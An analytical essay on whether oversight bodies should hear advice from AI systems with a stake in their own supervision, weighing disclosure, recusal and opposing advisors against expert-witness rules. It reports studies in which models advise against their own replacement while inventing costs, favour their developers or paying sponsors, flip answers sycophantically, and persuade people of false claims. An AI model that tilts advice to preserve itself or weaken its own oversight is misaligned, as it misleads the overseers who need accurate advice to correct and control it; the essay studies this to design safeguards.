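# Alternatives to banning advice from an AI with a stake in the answer: disclosure, recusal and opposing advisors

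## What interested AI advice is and what a ban would cost

Governments have begun to write rules for AI systems, and the officials who write and apply them can ask the systems themselves for advice, including on how closely AI should be supervised. Suppose a public agency tests each new version of a developer's AI system for dangerous behaviour before release and can hold it back if it fails. The developer asks the agency to drop this review. Whether that is wise depends on what earlier tests found, how the system behaves in unusual conditions and how soon a fault would be discovered after release. The agency's staff could ask the system, which has processed the incident logs and helped run the developer's own tests, and so can draw on more of the relevant material than anyone at the agency.

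The AI system's answer would be interested advice, meaning advice from a person or system that gains or loses by what the listener decides. The agency is the overseer, the body that decides what an AI system may do and can correct or stop it. Interested advice is common and often good. Surgeons earn money from the operations they recommend, but patients who refused to hear surgeons' advice about surgery would mostly decide worse. Still, a patient cannot easily tell how much of the recommendation comes from experience and how much from the fee. The agency could avoid this problem by refusing to hear the AI system at all, but it might lose useful advice. How much it would lose depends on how badly a stake biases the advice and on who else could answer the question.

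### Where the stake comes from

The system's stake can come from the company that built it, from the instructions of whoever deploys it, or from dispositions it acquired in training. The company's commercial interests are largely public, and an oversight agency can demand to see the instructions, but only testing will reveal a disposition.

The developer's commercial interest is the most obvious of these interests. A review before release takes time and money, and the industry spends heavily to prevent strict rules. IBTimes UK reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in August 2025 that they would put $100 million into a political committee campaigning against strict AI regulation. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, predicts that AI companies will lobby against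 restraint and warns that they may use their own systems to win over the public.

Some models already favour their developer in what they write, whether or not anyone orders it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven AI companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 different prompts, including whether the story was a reason to regulate the company more and how regulators should respond. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was to the company. The analysis adjusts for how favourable each model is in general and how mild each story is, so the result measures only the extra favour a company's models show to that company. On a scale where 1 would mean complete favour to the maker and complete disfavour to everyone else, the figure was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. The researchers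 found no such effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google. These are averages over all the prompts, so the tilt on questions about regulation alone could be larger or smaller. The paper also leaves the cause open. A company may have intended the tilt or produced it by accident, for instance by training on its employees' writing, or the tilt may have emerged in training on its own.

A deployer, the business or office that offers a model to users, can influence the model's advice more directly. It normally writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not see. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, used one to create a conflict of interest. They set up models as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt that suggested but did not require prioritizing airlines that paid the booking company a commission. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model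 had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

In a follow-up test, Wu and colleagues varied the commission between 1% and 20%. The models responded less consistently to this than to the flight's cost relative to the customer's wealth. The suggestion in the prompt seems to have mattered more than the size of the commission, although models that already favoured the sponsor almost every time could hardly have favoured it more. In another test, the researchers told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many complied at least in part, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Lifting a safety review is a very different decision from booking a flight,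 but an agency that used the system through the developer's own website would, like the customer, be unable to see the developer's instructions or be sure that its own would override them.

Dispositions from training are the hardest to observe, because a model can deny having any. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, therefore ignored what models say about themselves and tested their advice instead. Each of the 1,000 scenarios compared a deployed system with a possible replacement that scored better on average, by up to five percentage points. Each model answered once as the deployed system and once as the replacement, with identical scores both times. The researchers counted the share of scenarios in which it advised against the switch as the deployed system but in favour of it as the replacement. A model that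 looked only at the scores would have a rate near zero. Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%, and the lowest rate was 3.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the deployed system, models often cited integration costs and operational risks that the scenario didn't mention, and as the replacement they dismissed the same costs. They did this most when the scores differed by less than two points.

Because a prompt assigned the roles, part of this effect may come from models following an instruction to play a part rather than from a disposition. But obedience cannot be the whole explanation, because adding an instruction to accept replacement lowered Qwen3-30B-Instruct's rate only from 77% to 32%.

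### Why a stake need not be a wish

When an AI system's advice reflects the developer's interest or the deployer's instructions, a company can profit from the resulting decision. When the advice reflects the system's own dispositions, it is less clear whether the system can gain or lose anything, but the agency can leave that question unsettled. Migliarini and colleagues define the "self" in self-preservation as the system's operational identity in a given context, without implying consciousness. They measure whether the recommendation changes when the adviser's position changes but the facts stay the same.

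Rules on human conflicts of interest also consider a person's position before their motives. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties has a conflict whether or not the shares would sway the judgment. The agency can likewise check whether dropping the review would change what the AI system is allowed to do or what its developer earns. If it would, the system has a stake. The agency still needs tests like the ones above to determine how much that stake distorts the advice.

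On this definition, an AI system has a conflict in nearly every question about AI rules. Unlike the judge, who can sell the shares, the system has an unavoidable conflict, meaning a stake it cannot give up. A low score for self-preservation also does not prove that advice is sound. In a further test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any rival, including some with weaker results, which Migliarini and colleagues interpret as possible over-deference.

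### Officials who already ask

Legislators have started using chatbots without waiting for rules on interested advice. The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT*, drawing on Washington Post reporting, says that members of the US Congress and their staff use chatbots to draft hearing questions and even amendments. Senator Tuberville compared the experience to talking to an expert. Congress has rules on AI use, but most of the staff who spoke to the Post did not know them. The rules listed in the article cover matters such as deepfakes, constituents' data and final versions of bills, and none concerns advice about AI. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that congressional staff also write legislation with Claude and ChatGPT. In Kansas, where lawmakers have no guidelines, KMUW's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse*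 (2026) describes a representative who told a committee meeting on AI that AI had helped write his remarks.

Politicians' use of AI is uneven. In *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) report the opposite complaint from critics, who think politicians cannot grasp how fast AI is changing unless they use it.

In a March 2026 video, Senator Bernie Sanders asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whether there should be a moratorium on new data centres for AI. Claude suggested targeted rules on data collection instead. When Sanders replied that industry money would block such rules, Claude called its own answer naive and endorsed the moratorium. The first answer suited AI developers and the second did not, so commercial interest cannot explain the whole exchange. Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026)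 attributes the reversal to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the person asking. An agency that asked a leading question could therefore get its own opinion back, worded like expert advice.

### What a ban would forbid, and its two costs

Under a ban, an AI could not argue about its own oversight to the people who oversee it, even if they asked. The agency's staff could have the system tabulate past test results, but they could not ask it whether to drop the review, and it could not volunteer a view. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on safety training, includes a similar rule against using AI models to lobby officials, legislators or regulators on policy. A ban would be narrower, since it concerns only the AI's own oversight, but it would expressly cover conversations that the official starts.

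A ban is attractive because it requires little of the agency. Staff who never hear an argument do not have to see through it. This matters more as the persuasion gap widens, which is the amount by which the advisor's ability to change the overseer's mind exceeds the overseer's ability to tell good arguments from bad. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can already persuade people better than human experts can, at least in writing. If the gap is large enough, a ban might be the only safe rule.

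The most obvious loss from a ban would be information. The companies being regulated hold almost all the expertise needed to govern advanced AI, according to von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila. Regulators have smaller budgets, struggle to recruit against private salaries and cannot see much of what companies treat as proprietary. But von Knebel also warns that companies can share only the evidence that suits them, and that a regulator without its own experts may never notice. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, similarly call some industry participation inevitable and desirable for the expertise it brings. Yet policy specialists named advocacy as a channel of industry influence in 13 of their 17 interviews, and the management of information in nine.

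The party with the best information does not necessarily share it with regulators. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 public comments on 40 US government dockets about AI, most of them proposed rules or requests for information, and extracted the sources each comment cited. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than other comments of the same length, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. A count of citations misses information only a company has, such as unpublished test results, so the agency cannot conclude that it would do fine without the developer's system.

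Techdirt goes further and argues that interviews with chatbots about themselves are not evidence of anything. If that were right in general, a ban would lose no useful information. The argument is strong against the Sanders video, in which a chatbot answered leading questions and cited no records that anyone could check. It is weaker in the agency's case, where the system can cite a particular test log that staff can open. A ban therefore loses the most information when the system's claims can be checked and nobody else would have known where to look.

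A ban would also require someone to draw the line between advocacy and a factual answer. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines from AlgorithmWatch, Helming and Marsh give the example of a chatbot asked how best to reduce traffic congestion. It might recommend congestion pricing as the most efficient solution, or more public transport as the fairest. Both answers are defensible on the facts, and they lead to different policies.

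The same thing can happen without a recommendation. Suppose the agency's staff ask only what the last six reviews found. The system could reply that five of the six found nothing serious, or that one caught a dangerous fault a week before release. Both statements are true, but a reader of the first would be readier to drop the review. Wu and colleagues saw this pattern in a flight experiment where the customer had asked for a different airline and the model could bring up the sponsored one. They detected no false statements about price, flight time or stopovers. But when Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the sponsored flight, it described it more favourably than the requested one about 95% of the time. The researchers had picked the sponsors at random, so an even-handed assistant would have favoured the sponsored flight in at most half the cases.

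Reading the rule closely does not settle such cases either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) checks test prompts from an earlier study against OpenAI's usage policy, which restricts lobbying. It can only class one prompt, a request for help building an AI system for political lobbying, as borderline, because a general outline of the steps may or may not count as "facilitating" the activity.

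Nobody is well placed to make these judgments. The developer and the system both have a stake in them. The agency has none, but it lacks much of the expertise it would need, which is why it consulted the system. If it forbade everything that might influence the decision as a precaution, it would lose the test results along with the advocacy.

### Four things to do with the advice instead

The alternatives to a ban come mostly from courts and public administration, where people with a stake in the outcome have long given advice. Under disclosure, the agency hears the system's view on the review together with a statement of what the developer and the system stand to gain. In Finke and Casper's study, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes disclosed its interest unprompted, pointing out that Anthropic had made it and that the reader should therefore be sceptical.

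Recusal removes a conflicted participant from one matter, usually with a replacement. The system would keep helping the agency with other work while someone else advised on the review. Finke and Casper also found one example in which Opus 4.7 declined to tell a user whether to boycott Anthropic and gave its conflict of interest as the reason.

Advisory committee rules limit a conflicted expert's role instead. The expert may, for example, answer the committee's questions without voting on its recommendation. Officials can also let a conflicted person take part by granting a waiver that includes their reasons. If the agency limited the system's role in a similar way, it could take test data and explanations from the system but no recommendation. This is close to a ban and brings back the problem of deciding where explanation ends.

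With a counterweight, the agency still receives the system's advice but uses a second advisor, a critic or an automated warning system to oppose it. This could be a rival developer's model assigned to argue for the review. The rival would have its own stake, since a developer may be glad to see a competitor's releases delayed.

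## How greater persuasiveness weakens a safeguard

Under most of these alternatives, the agency still listens to an advisor with a stake in the answer. That works as long as the staff find the system's good arguments more convincing than its bad ones. A more persuasive system could reduce this difference, because skill at arguing can help a false claim as much as a true one. Two probabilities are enough to show the effect.

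### The persuasion gap in two numbers

Suppose the system claims that the agency can safely drop the review. Let *t* be the probability that this claim convinces the staff when it is true, and *f* the probability that it convinces them when it is false. Assume that such claims are true half the time and that the staff act on what they end up believing. When the claim is true, they decide correctly with probability *t*. When it is false, they decide correctly only if they remain unconvinced, which has probability 1 − *f*. Each case arises half the time, so the share of correct decisions is:

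accuracy = (*t* + 1 − *f*) / 2

To illustrate with invented numbers, a moderately persuasive advisor might have *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.3, and the staff would then decide correctly 75% of the time. A highly persuasive advisor might have *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.90, which lowers accuracy to 52.5%, barely better than tossing a coin. The second advisor's success rate is 15 points higher on true claims but 60 points higher on false ones. The formula for accuracy can be rewritten as 1/2 + (*t* − *f*)/2, so accuracy depends only on the difference between *t* and *f*. The persuasion gap is wide when both numbers are high and close together. The advisor then nearly always changes the staff's minds, and their judgment does little to separate true claims from false ones.

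Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same result from the staff's point of view. If half of all claims are true, the probability that a claim is true, given that the advisor convinced them of it, is *t*/(*t* + *f*). This is 73% for the moderately persuasive advisor. For the highly persuasive one it is 51%, barely above the initial 50%, so being convinced is almost no evidence that the claim is true. The staff would learn more when that advisor failed to convince them, because the probability that the claim was true would drop to one in three, but this would happen in only 7.5% of cases.

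This result depends heavily on the assumption that half of the claims are true. If the system seldom argued for anything false, and nine in ten of its claims were true, the staff would decide correctly 86.5% of the time with the highly persuasive advisor and 79% with the moderate one. The two advisors would lead to equally accurate decisions if 80% of the claims were true. Persuasiveness is therefore a problem mainly in an advisor that argues for its side whether or not that side is right, and a stake may lead an advisor to do this.

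The formula also counts both kinds of mistake equally, though the agency probably should not. Keeping an unnecessary review wastes time and money, while dropping a necessary one could allow a dangerous system to be released. With *f* at 0.90, the agency would drop the review in nine out of ten cases where it was needed.

### True and false claims in a paid quiz

To measure *t* and *f*, researchers need questions with known answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants for correct answers on a quiz of ten questions with two options each. Some participants worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money whenever the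 quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

The table shows the results alongside the two illustrative advisors. The last two columns come from applying the formulas above to the rates at which quiz takers followed the persuader.

| Advisor | Followed when right (*t*) | Followed when wrong (*f*) | Accuracy | Chance that a convincing claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately persuasive (illustrative) | 80% | 30% | 75% | 73% |
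| Highly persuasive (illustrative) | 95% | 90% | 52.5% | 51% |
| Paid humans (Liu and colleagues) | 85.1% | 35.4% | 74.9% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Liu and colleagues) | 88.6% | 45.7% | 71.5% | 66% |

Claude outdid the paid humans by 3.5 points when it argued for the right answer and by 10.3 points when it argued for the wrong one. This is a much milder version of the illustrative pattern. Quiz takers who followed a persuader were not necessarily convinced by it, since many would have chosen the right answer anyway. People who worked alone got 70.2% right.

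Liu and colleagues also scored accuracy directly, and their figures differ somewhat from the formula's. Compared with working alone, people were 12.2 points more accurate when Claude argued for the right answer and 15.1 points less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders raised and lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. So with an equal mix of true and false claims, people who listened to Claude were about as accurate as they would have been without advice.

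A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, found no reliable advantage over humans on true claims but a clear one on false claims, where the model succeeded 34.7% of the time and humans 28.2%. The human figures came from the earlier experiment, so this comparison is weaker.

Quiz takers did learn from experience. Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, mostly because people stopped following its false claims. Those who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed it less afterwards, in 60.5% of cases instead of 72.6%. A bad track record can therefore lower *f*, but in these cases people already knew enough to recognise the error. An agency that discovers a missed fault only after a release would have few such chances to learn, and each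 would come from a damaging mistake.

One quiz with a model from October 2024 is not enough to show how *t* and *f* change as systems improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this as a gap in the evidence, noting that researchers understand little about whether AI systems can induce true and false beliefs equally well.

### What makes a system persuasive

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions, which have no answer key and so cannot yield *t* and *f*. They do show what makes a model persuasive and how that affects the accuracy of its claims. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation,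 which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group.

A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points of persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o, probably equal in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change the user's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This made a small open model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. An agency therefore cannot judge how persuasive an advisor is by its size, and any measurements the agency makes may be out of date once the developer retrains the model.

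Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence did far more, making it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Across the experiments, models that made more checkable claims per conversation tended to change more minds.

They also tended to make more false claims. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the figure for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was only 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining every technique that worked would produce a shift of 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate. However, the false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. One model told to make up information made more false claims but persuaded no better. In *How do AI models persuade?*,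 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the study, suggests that a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material.

The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* point to the same mechanism. Elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half over each, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. Debaters who had practised against the AI with a coaching tool still lost to it. When limited to human length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters.

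Most importantly for an overseer, listeners were largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated with the listener's sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. If the agency's staff were no better at spotting false claims, *f* would rise along with *t* whenever the system had more to say.

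The agency could demand short, slow answers. That might make the system only as persuasive as a coached debating champion, who still moved opinions by almost ten points. The experiments also don't establish that people get better at spotting false claims when they receive fewer of them. Telling people that they are dealing with an AI doesn't reliably protect them either. In related experiments described in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), participants knew this in advance, and chatbots still shifted opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points.

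### From paid volunteers to officials

Nearly all of this evidence comes from paid strangers in short text chats. They had no colleagues to consult and little reason to check anything later. The agency's staff could take weeks over the decision, open the test logs and ask an outside expert. They would also know more about the subject, though this may protect them only modestly. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among less informed listeners and 5.4 points among better informed ones.

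The AI's effect on opinions in these experiments also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. This is reassuring about public opinion but less so about the agency, which only has to be convinced on the day it decides and whose decision to drop the review would stand until someone reversed it.

Some observers doubt that laboratory results are a good guide to AI's real-world influence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, calls the experimental set-ups contrived. Linch gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of real-world effects, and places AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, between that of the median person and the median professional. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that the hard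 part of persuasion is getting people's attention, followed by changing views they already hold. Both arguments are stronger for election campaigns than for the agency, because staff who ask a system for advice have already given it their attention and may be asking because they have not made up their minds.

Some newer studies measure decisions as well as opinions. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 120 participants, users who had no protection chose what a model with a hidden goal was pushing for in 65.4% of decisions about matters such as hiring and investment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the effects varied by country and by topic (public policy,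 finance or health). It would be unwise to apply figures from any of these settings to AI oversight.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. The agency could therefore read its conversations with the system, find few obvious tricks and still have been misled.

### A test for every remedy

None of these experiments measured *t* and *f* for officials deciding how closely to supervise an AI system, and the values could change with every new model. It would be risky to choose a safeguard that works only if officials can always tell the advisor's good arguments from its bad ones, so the test for each remedy is whether it still works when they can't.

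Disclosure gives the staff a reason to doubt the system but leaves them to work out which claims to doubt. Suppose that learning of the stake makes them 30 percentage points less likely to believe any claim from the highly persuasive advisor. Then *t* falls from 0.95 to 0.65 and *f* from 0.90 to 0.60, and accuracy stays at 52.5%. The agency would drop fewer necessary reviews but keep more unnecessary ones. Disclosure raises accuracy only if it lowers *f* more than it lowers *t*.

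An opposing advisor could point out flaws that the staff would have missed. But if the staff cannot judge the exchange, the more persuasive side may win whether or not it is right. Researchers have tried to measure how often that happens by having AI systems debate each other before a less capable judge.

Committee rules can bar an expert with a conflict of interest from voting, which keeps that expert's vote out of the count even when nobody can fault the expert's reasoning. But the expert can still persuade the other members before they vote.

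Recusal spares the staff from judging the conflicted system's argument, but they still have to rely on a replacement that may be just as persuasive. A replacement with no stake in the review has less reason to argue for a false claim, so a larger share of what it tells the staff should be true. For the two illustrative advisors, persuasiveness became an advantage once that share passed 80%. Recusal could therefore protect an agency that cannot judge arguments, if the agency can find a replacement and verify that it has no stake.

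## Disclosure on the model of expert witnesses

Courts face the same difficulty as the agency whenever a case depends on specialist knowledge. A jury may have to decide whether a chemical caused an illness or whether a prisoner is likely to offend again, and the people who know most about such questions are usually paid to testify. In US and English trials, each side normally hires its own experts. US law generally presumes that these experts will interpret the data impartially whoever hired them, as Neal (2016) notes in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* But a party that wants its expert heard must first disclose the expert's opinions, sources and pay, and the judge can still exclude the evidence.

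The agency could offer the developer a similar bargain. It would hear the system's view on whether to drop the review, provided that the developer first disclosed enough for someone to test that view.

### What a paid expert has to reveal

Rule 26(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what an expert must disclose in US federal civil cases. *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure for the Financial Expert Witness*, a textbook chapter, quotes the rule's opening, which requires a written report that the expert has prepared and signed. The report must state all the opinions the expert will give, with the basis and reasons for them, so that nobody hears a theory for the first time at trial.

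The remaining items in *Rule 26* of the Rules of Civil Procedure help the other side test those opinions. The report must list the facts or data the expert considered, which can include material the expert read and then set aside. It must also contain any exhibits, the expert's qualifications and all the expert's publications from the previous ten years. It must list every case in which the expert testified during the previous four years and state the expert's pay for the current one.

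An expert's past testimony can show which side they usually work for. *Expert Asymmetry* (Granato, Callister and Pang, 2026), a study of a decade of US securities class actions, found that experts worked almost entirely for plaintiffs or almost entirely for defendants. Pay is informative too, though the stated figure may be incomplete. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, found that the hourly rates in economists' reports averaged $1,149 for defendants' experts and $839 for plaintiffs'. Some of the defendants' experts also received a percentage of their consulting firm's billings, which the hourly rate does not include.

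Not every expert witness has to file a full report. Judge Grant (2023) held in an appeals court decision that the duty depends on when and why a witness came to the case, not on what the testimony is about. Under this test, an AI system could be required to file one or be exempt. It helped run the developer's tests long before the agency wanted its opinion, much as a doctor may treat a patient long before the patient sues. The agency would do better to require full disclosure whenever the system has a stake in the answer.

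Rule 26(a)(2)(B) does not mention the instructions an expert received, and US rules shield most conversations between lawyers and the experts they hire. In England and Wales, Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules requires an expert's report in a civil case to state the substance of all material instructions, written or oral. Part 35 also gives experts a duty to help the court that overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay them, and experts must declare in the report that they have complied with this duty.

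Now that expert witnesses use chatbots, US courts are facing the question of whether the experts' instructions to them must be disclosed. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a case in which a federal magistrate judge ordered a party to hand over its expert's AI prompts, reasoning that they were part of the expert's method. The order is on hold while a district judge reviews it. In a Texas case about a deadly factory explosion, an engineer testifying for the manufacturer 3M handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during a deposition. One prompt asked the chatbot to "show how 3M is 0% at fault." A reader of the engineer's finished report could not have known that its conclusion came before the analysis.

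### How courts use the disclosures

The opposing lawyers in the Texas case called the engineer as a witness and questioned him about the chat history in front of the jury, which later assigned 30% of the fault to 3M. Nobody can tell how much the prompts contributed to that verdict, but the case illustrates how disclosure in a trial helps an opponent who has the motive, the time and often an expert of their own to find what is wrong with the evidence. Jurors do not have to work out from a list of fees how far to discount an opinion, which experiments on disclosure suggest people do badly.

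The judge provides a separate protection. A party that fails to disclose an expert's testimony properly risks losing it altogether, as Brooks Kushman's *When Is a Full Expert Report Required?* (2026) warns. Even after full disclosure, the evidence must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering the expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury;
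- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The rule has expressly stated this standard of proof only since 2023. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to weigh instead of enforcing them before admitting the evidence. An overseeing agency faces a similar problem if it hears all the advice and promises to discount whatever seems unreliable, because a persuasive advisor can overwhelm the judgment this requires. Under a version of Rule 702, the developer would have to show that the advice is reliable before the decision makers saw it.

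### Experts who did not know they were biased

Disclosure would be less necessary if professional ethics kept paid experts neutral. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They offered free training in two standard tests for assessing offenders, on condition that the experts return to score case files for pay. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 experts signed up and 108 came back. Each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer who said he worked for the prosecution or for the defence, a side the researchers had chosen at random. According to their grant report on Grantome, a database of research grants, the lawyer also hinted at more paid work.

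All the experts then scored the same three main files. On the Psychopathy Checklist, which runs from 0 to 40, those who believed they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average. Murrie and colleagues also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert. In 29% of these pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary scoring error should produce less than 3% of the time. The gap was smaller on the Static-99R, which leaves less to the scorer's judgment. The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists would call large.

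*Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, points out that not every expert was biased. Those who were seem not to have known it. Pacific Standard reports that after the researchers sent participants their scores, public employees said private practitioners were the ones vulnerable to bias, and older experts blamed younger ones. An expert unaware of their bias could sincerely sign the English declaration of duty to the court and still favour the client.

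Later studies have had mixed results. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) cites research on real Canadian cases with findings similar to Murrie's. It also describes two sets of experiments that used the same case materials and letters from lawyers, but only one set produced the bias. In the paper's own experiment, 159 German psychologists and psychology students, supposedly hired by the defence, the child's lawyer or the court, judged a child's allegation of abuse in a deliberately ambiguous case.

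The participants' ratings of the allegation did not differ significantly by who had hired them, although they leaned in the expected direction. But in choosing evidence, those working for the defence put more weight on facts that undermined the allegation than those working for the child's lawyer did, a barely significant difference of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. A structured method for comparing competing explanations made no significant difference. More than half of the participants were students, and the case was a written summary, so these results may not carry over to experienced experts in real trials. They do suggest why a court would want to see all the data an expert considered, since a slant may show in what the expert emphasizes before it shows in the conclusion.

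Disclosure under Rule 26 would have revealed little in the Murrie experiment. The experts on both sides earned the same fee, read the same files and had taken the same training, so their reports would have matched on most of the required items. A reader would have known which way each expert might lean, but not whether the expert did or by how much. Only comparing them with experts hired by the other side showed that. A court cannot make this comparison with a single human expert, because the expert cannot forget which side hired them, but an agency can come much closer to making it with an AI system.

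### Letting the court choose the expert

If experts tend to favour whoever hires them, the court could hire them instead. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a US judge appoint an expert agreed on by the parties or chosen by the judge. The expert must consent and tell both sides what they found, and either side may then question the expert. In most civil cases, the parties pay the expert in shares that the judge sets. They can still call their own experts. English courts can go further and direct the parties to use a single joint expert.

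Giving partisan experts a better procedure does not seem to achieve the same thing. *Testing the waters* (Perillo, Perillo and colleagues, 2021) examined concurrent testimony, in which opposing experts testify together and discuss the case with each other. Experts who initially favoured one side remained partial to it whether or not they testified concurrently, and their bias did not fade as the case went on. The researchers had expected the experts' opinions to converge.

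The agency could copy Rule 706 by running the developer's system on its own computers, with its own instructions and at its own expense. This would remove the deployer's influence but not the developer's, because a hired expert's stake comes largely from being hired, while much of an AI system's bias may come from its training. The English duty to the court would also be hard to apply to an AI system. The agency could write the duty into the instructions, but Wu and colleagues found that a booking assistant can keep favouring a sponsor after being told to serve only the customer.

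### A rule for machine evidence that has stalled

US judges have spent three years considering whether AI output needs its own evidence rule. Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it does not clearly cover output that a party submits without an expert, such as an answer printed by a technician who typed in the question. A proposed Rule 707 would hold such output to Rule 702's four requirements.

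The proposal is not in force and may never be. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Many commenters found "machine-generated" too broad, and in May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule but declined to advance it. No version could take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that outside specialists who spoke to the committee in October struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary software output. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

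The May draft is still useful to an overseer because its explanatory note lists what a judge should ask about an AI system. The judge should consider whether the training data suit the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. The judge should also ask about the records the system keeps, whether someone can reproduce its output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output, unless validation studies show a low rate of error.

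These questions are about reliability, and none is directly about who gains from the answer. The closest is a request for the kind of information a human expert would disclose, which could include pay. The note also acknowledges that the other side cannot cross-examine an AI system. This is plainly true of one of the committee's examples, a program that compares two paintings. A chatbot does answer questions, but each answer gives a persuasive system another chance to persuade, and it faces no penalty for lying under oath. But its questioner, unlike a trial lawyer, can start again with a copy that remembers nothing of the last attempt.

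### What an AI advisor would disclose

The agency could base its own list on these rules. The system would give its recommendation, its reasons and every record it processed, including any it left out of its argument.

The developer would disclose its stake, as an expert witness discloses a fee. That stake includes more than what the agency pays to use the system, just as an economist may receive a share of the firm's billings on top of an hourly rate. The developer would also report how many weeks a review adds to each release and how much revenue it loses in that time. Finally, it would list what the system itself cannot do now but could do without a review.

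The instructions in force would include the system prompt and any documents the developer's software adds to the conversation. They should also include any processing of an answer before it reaches the staff, since a copy of the prompt would not reveal a filter like the one Hackenburg and colleagues used to pick the most persuasive draft.

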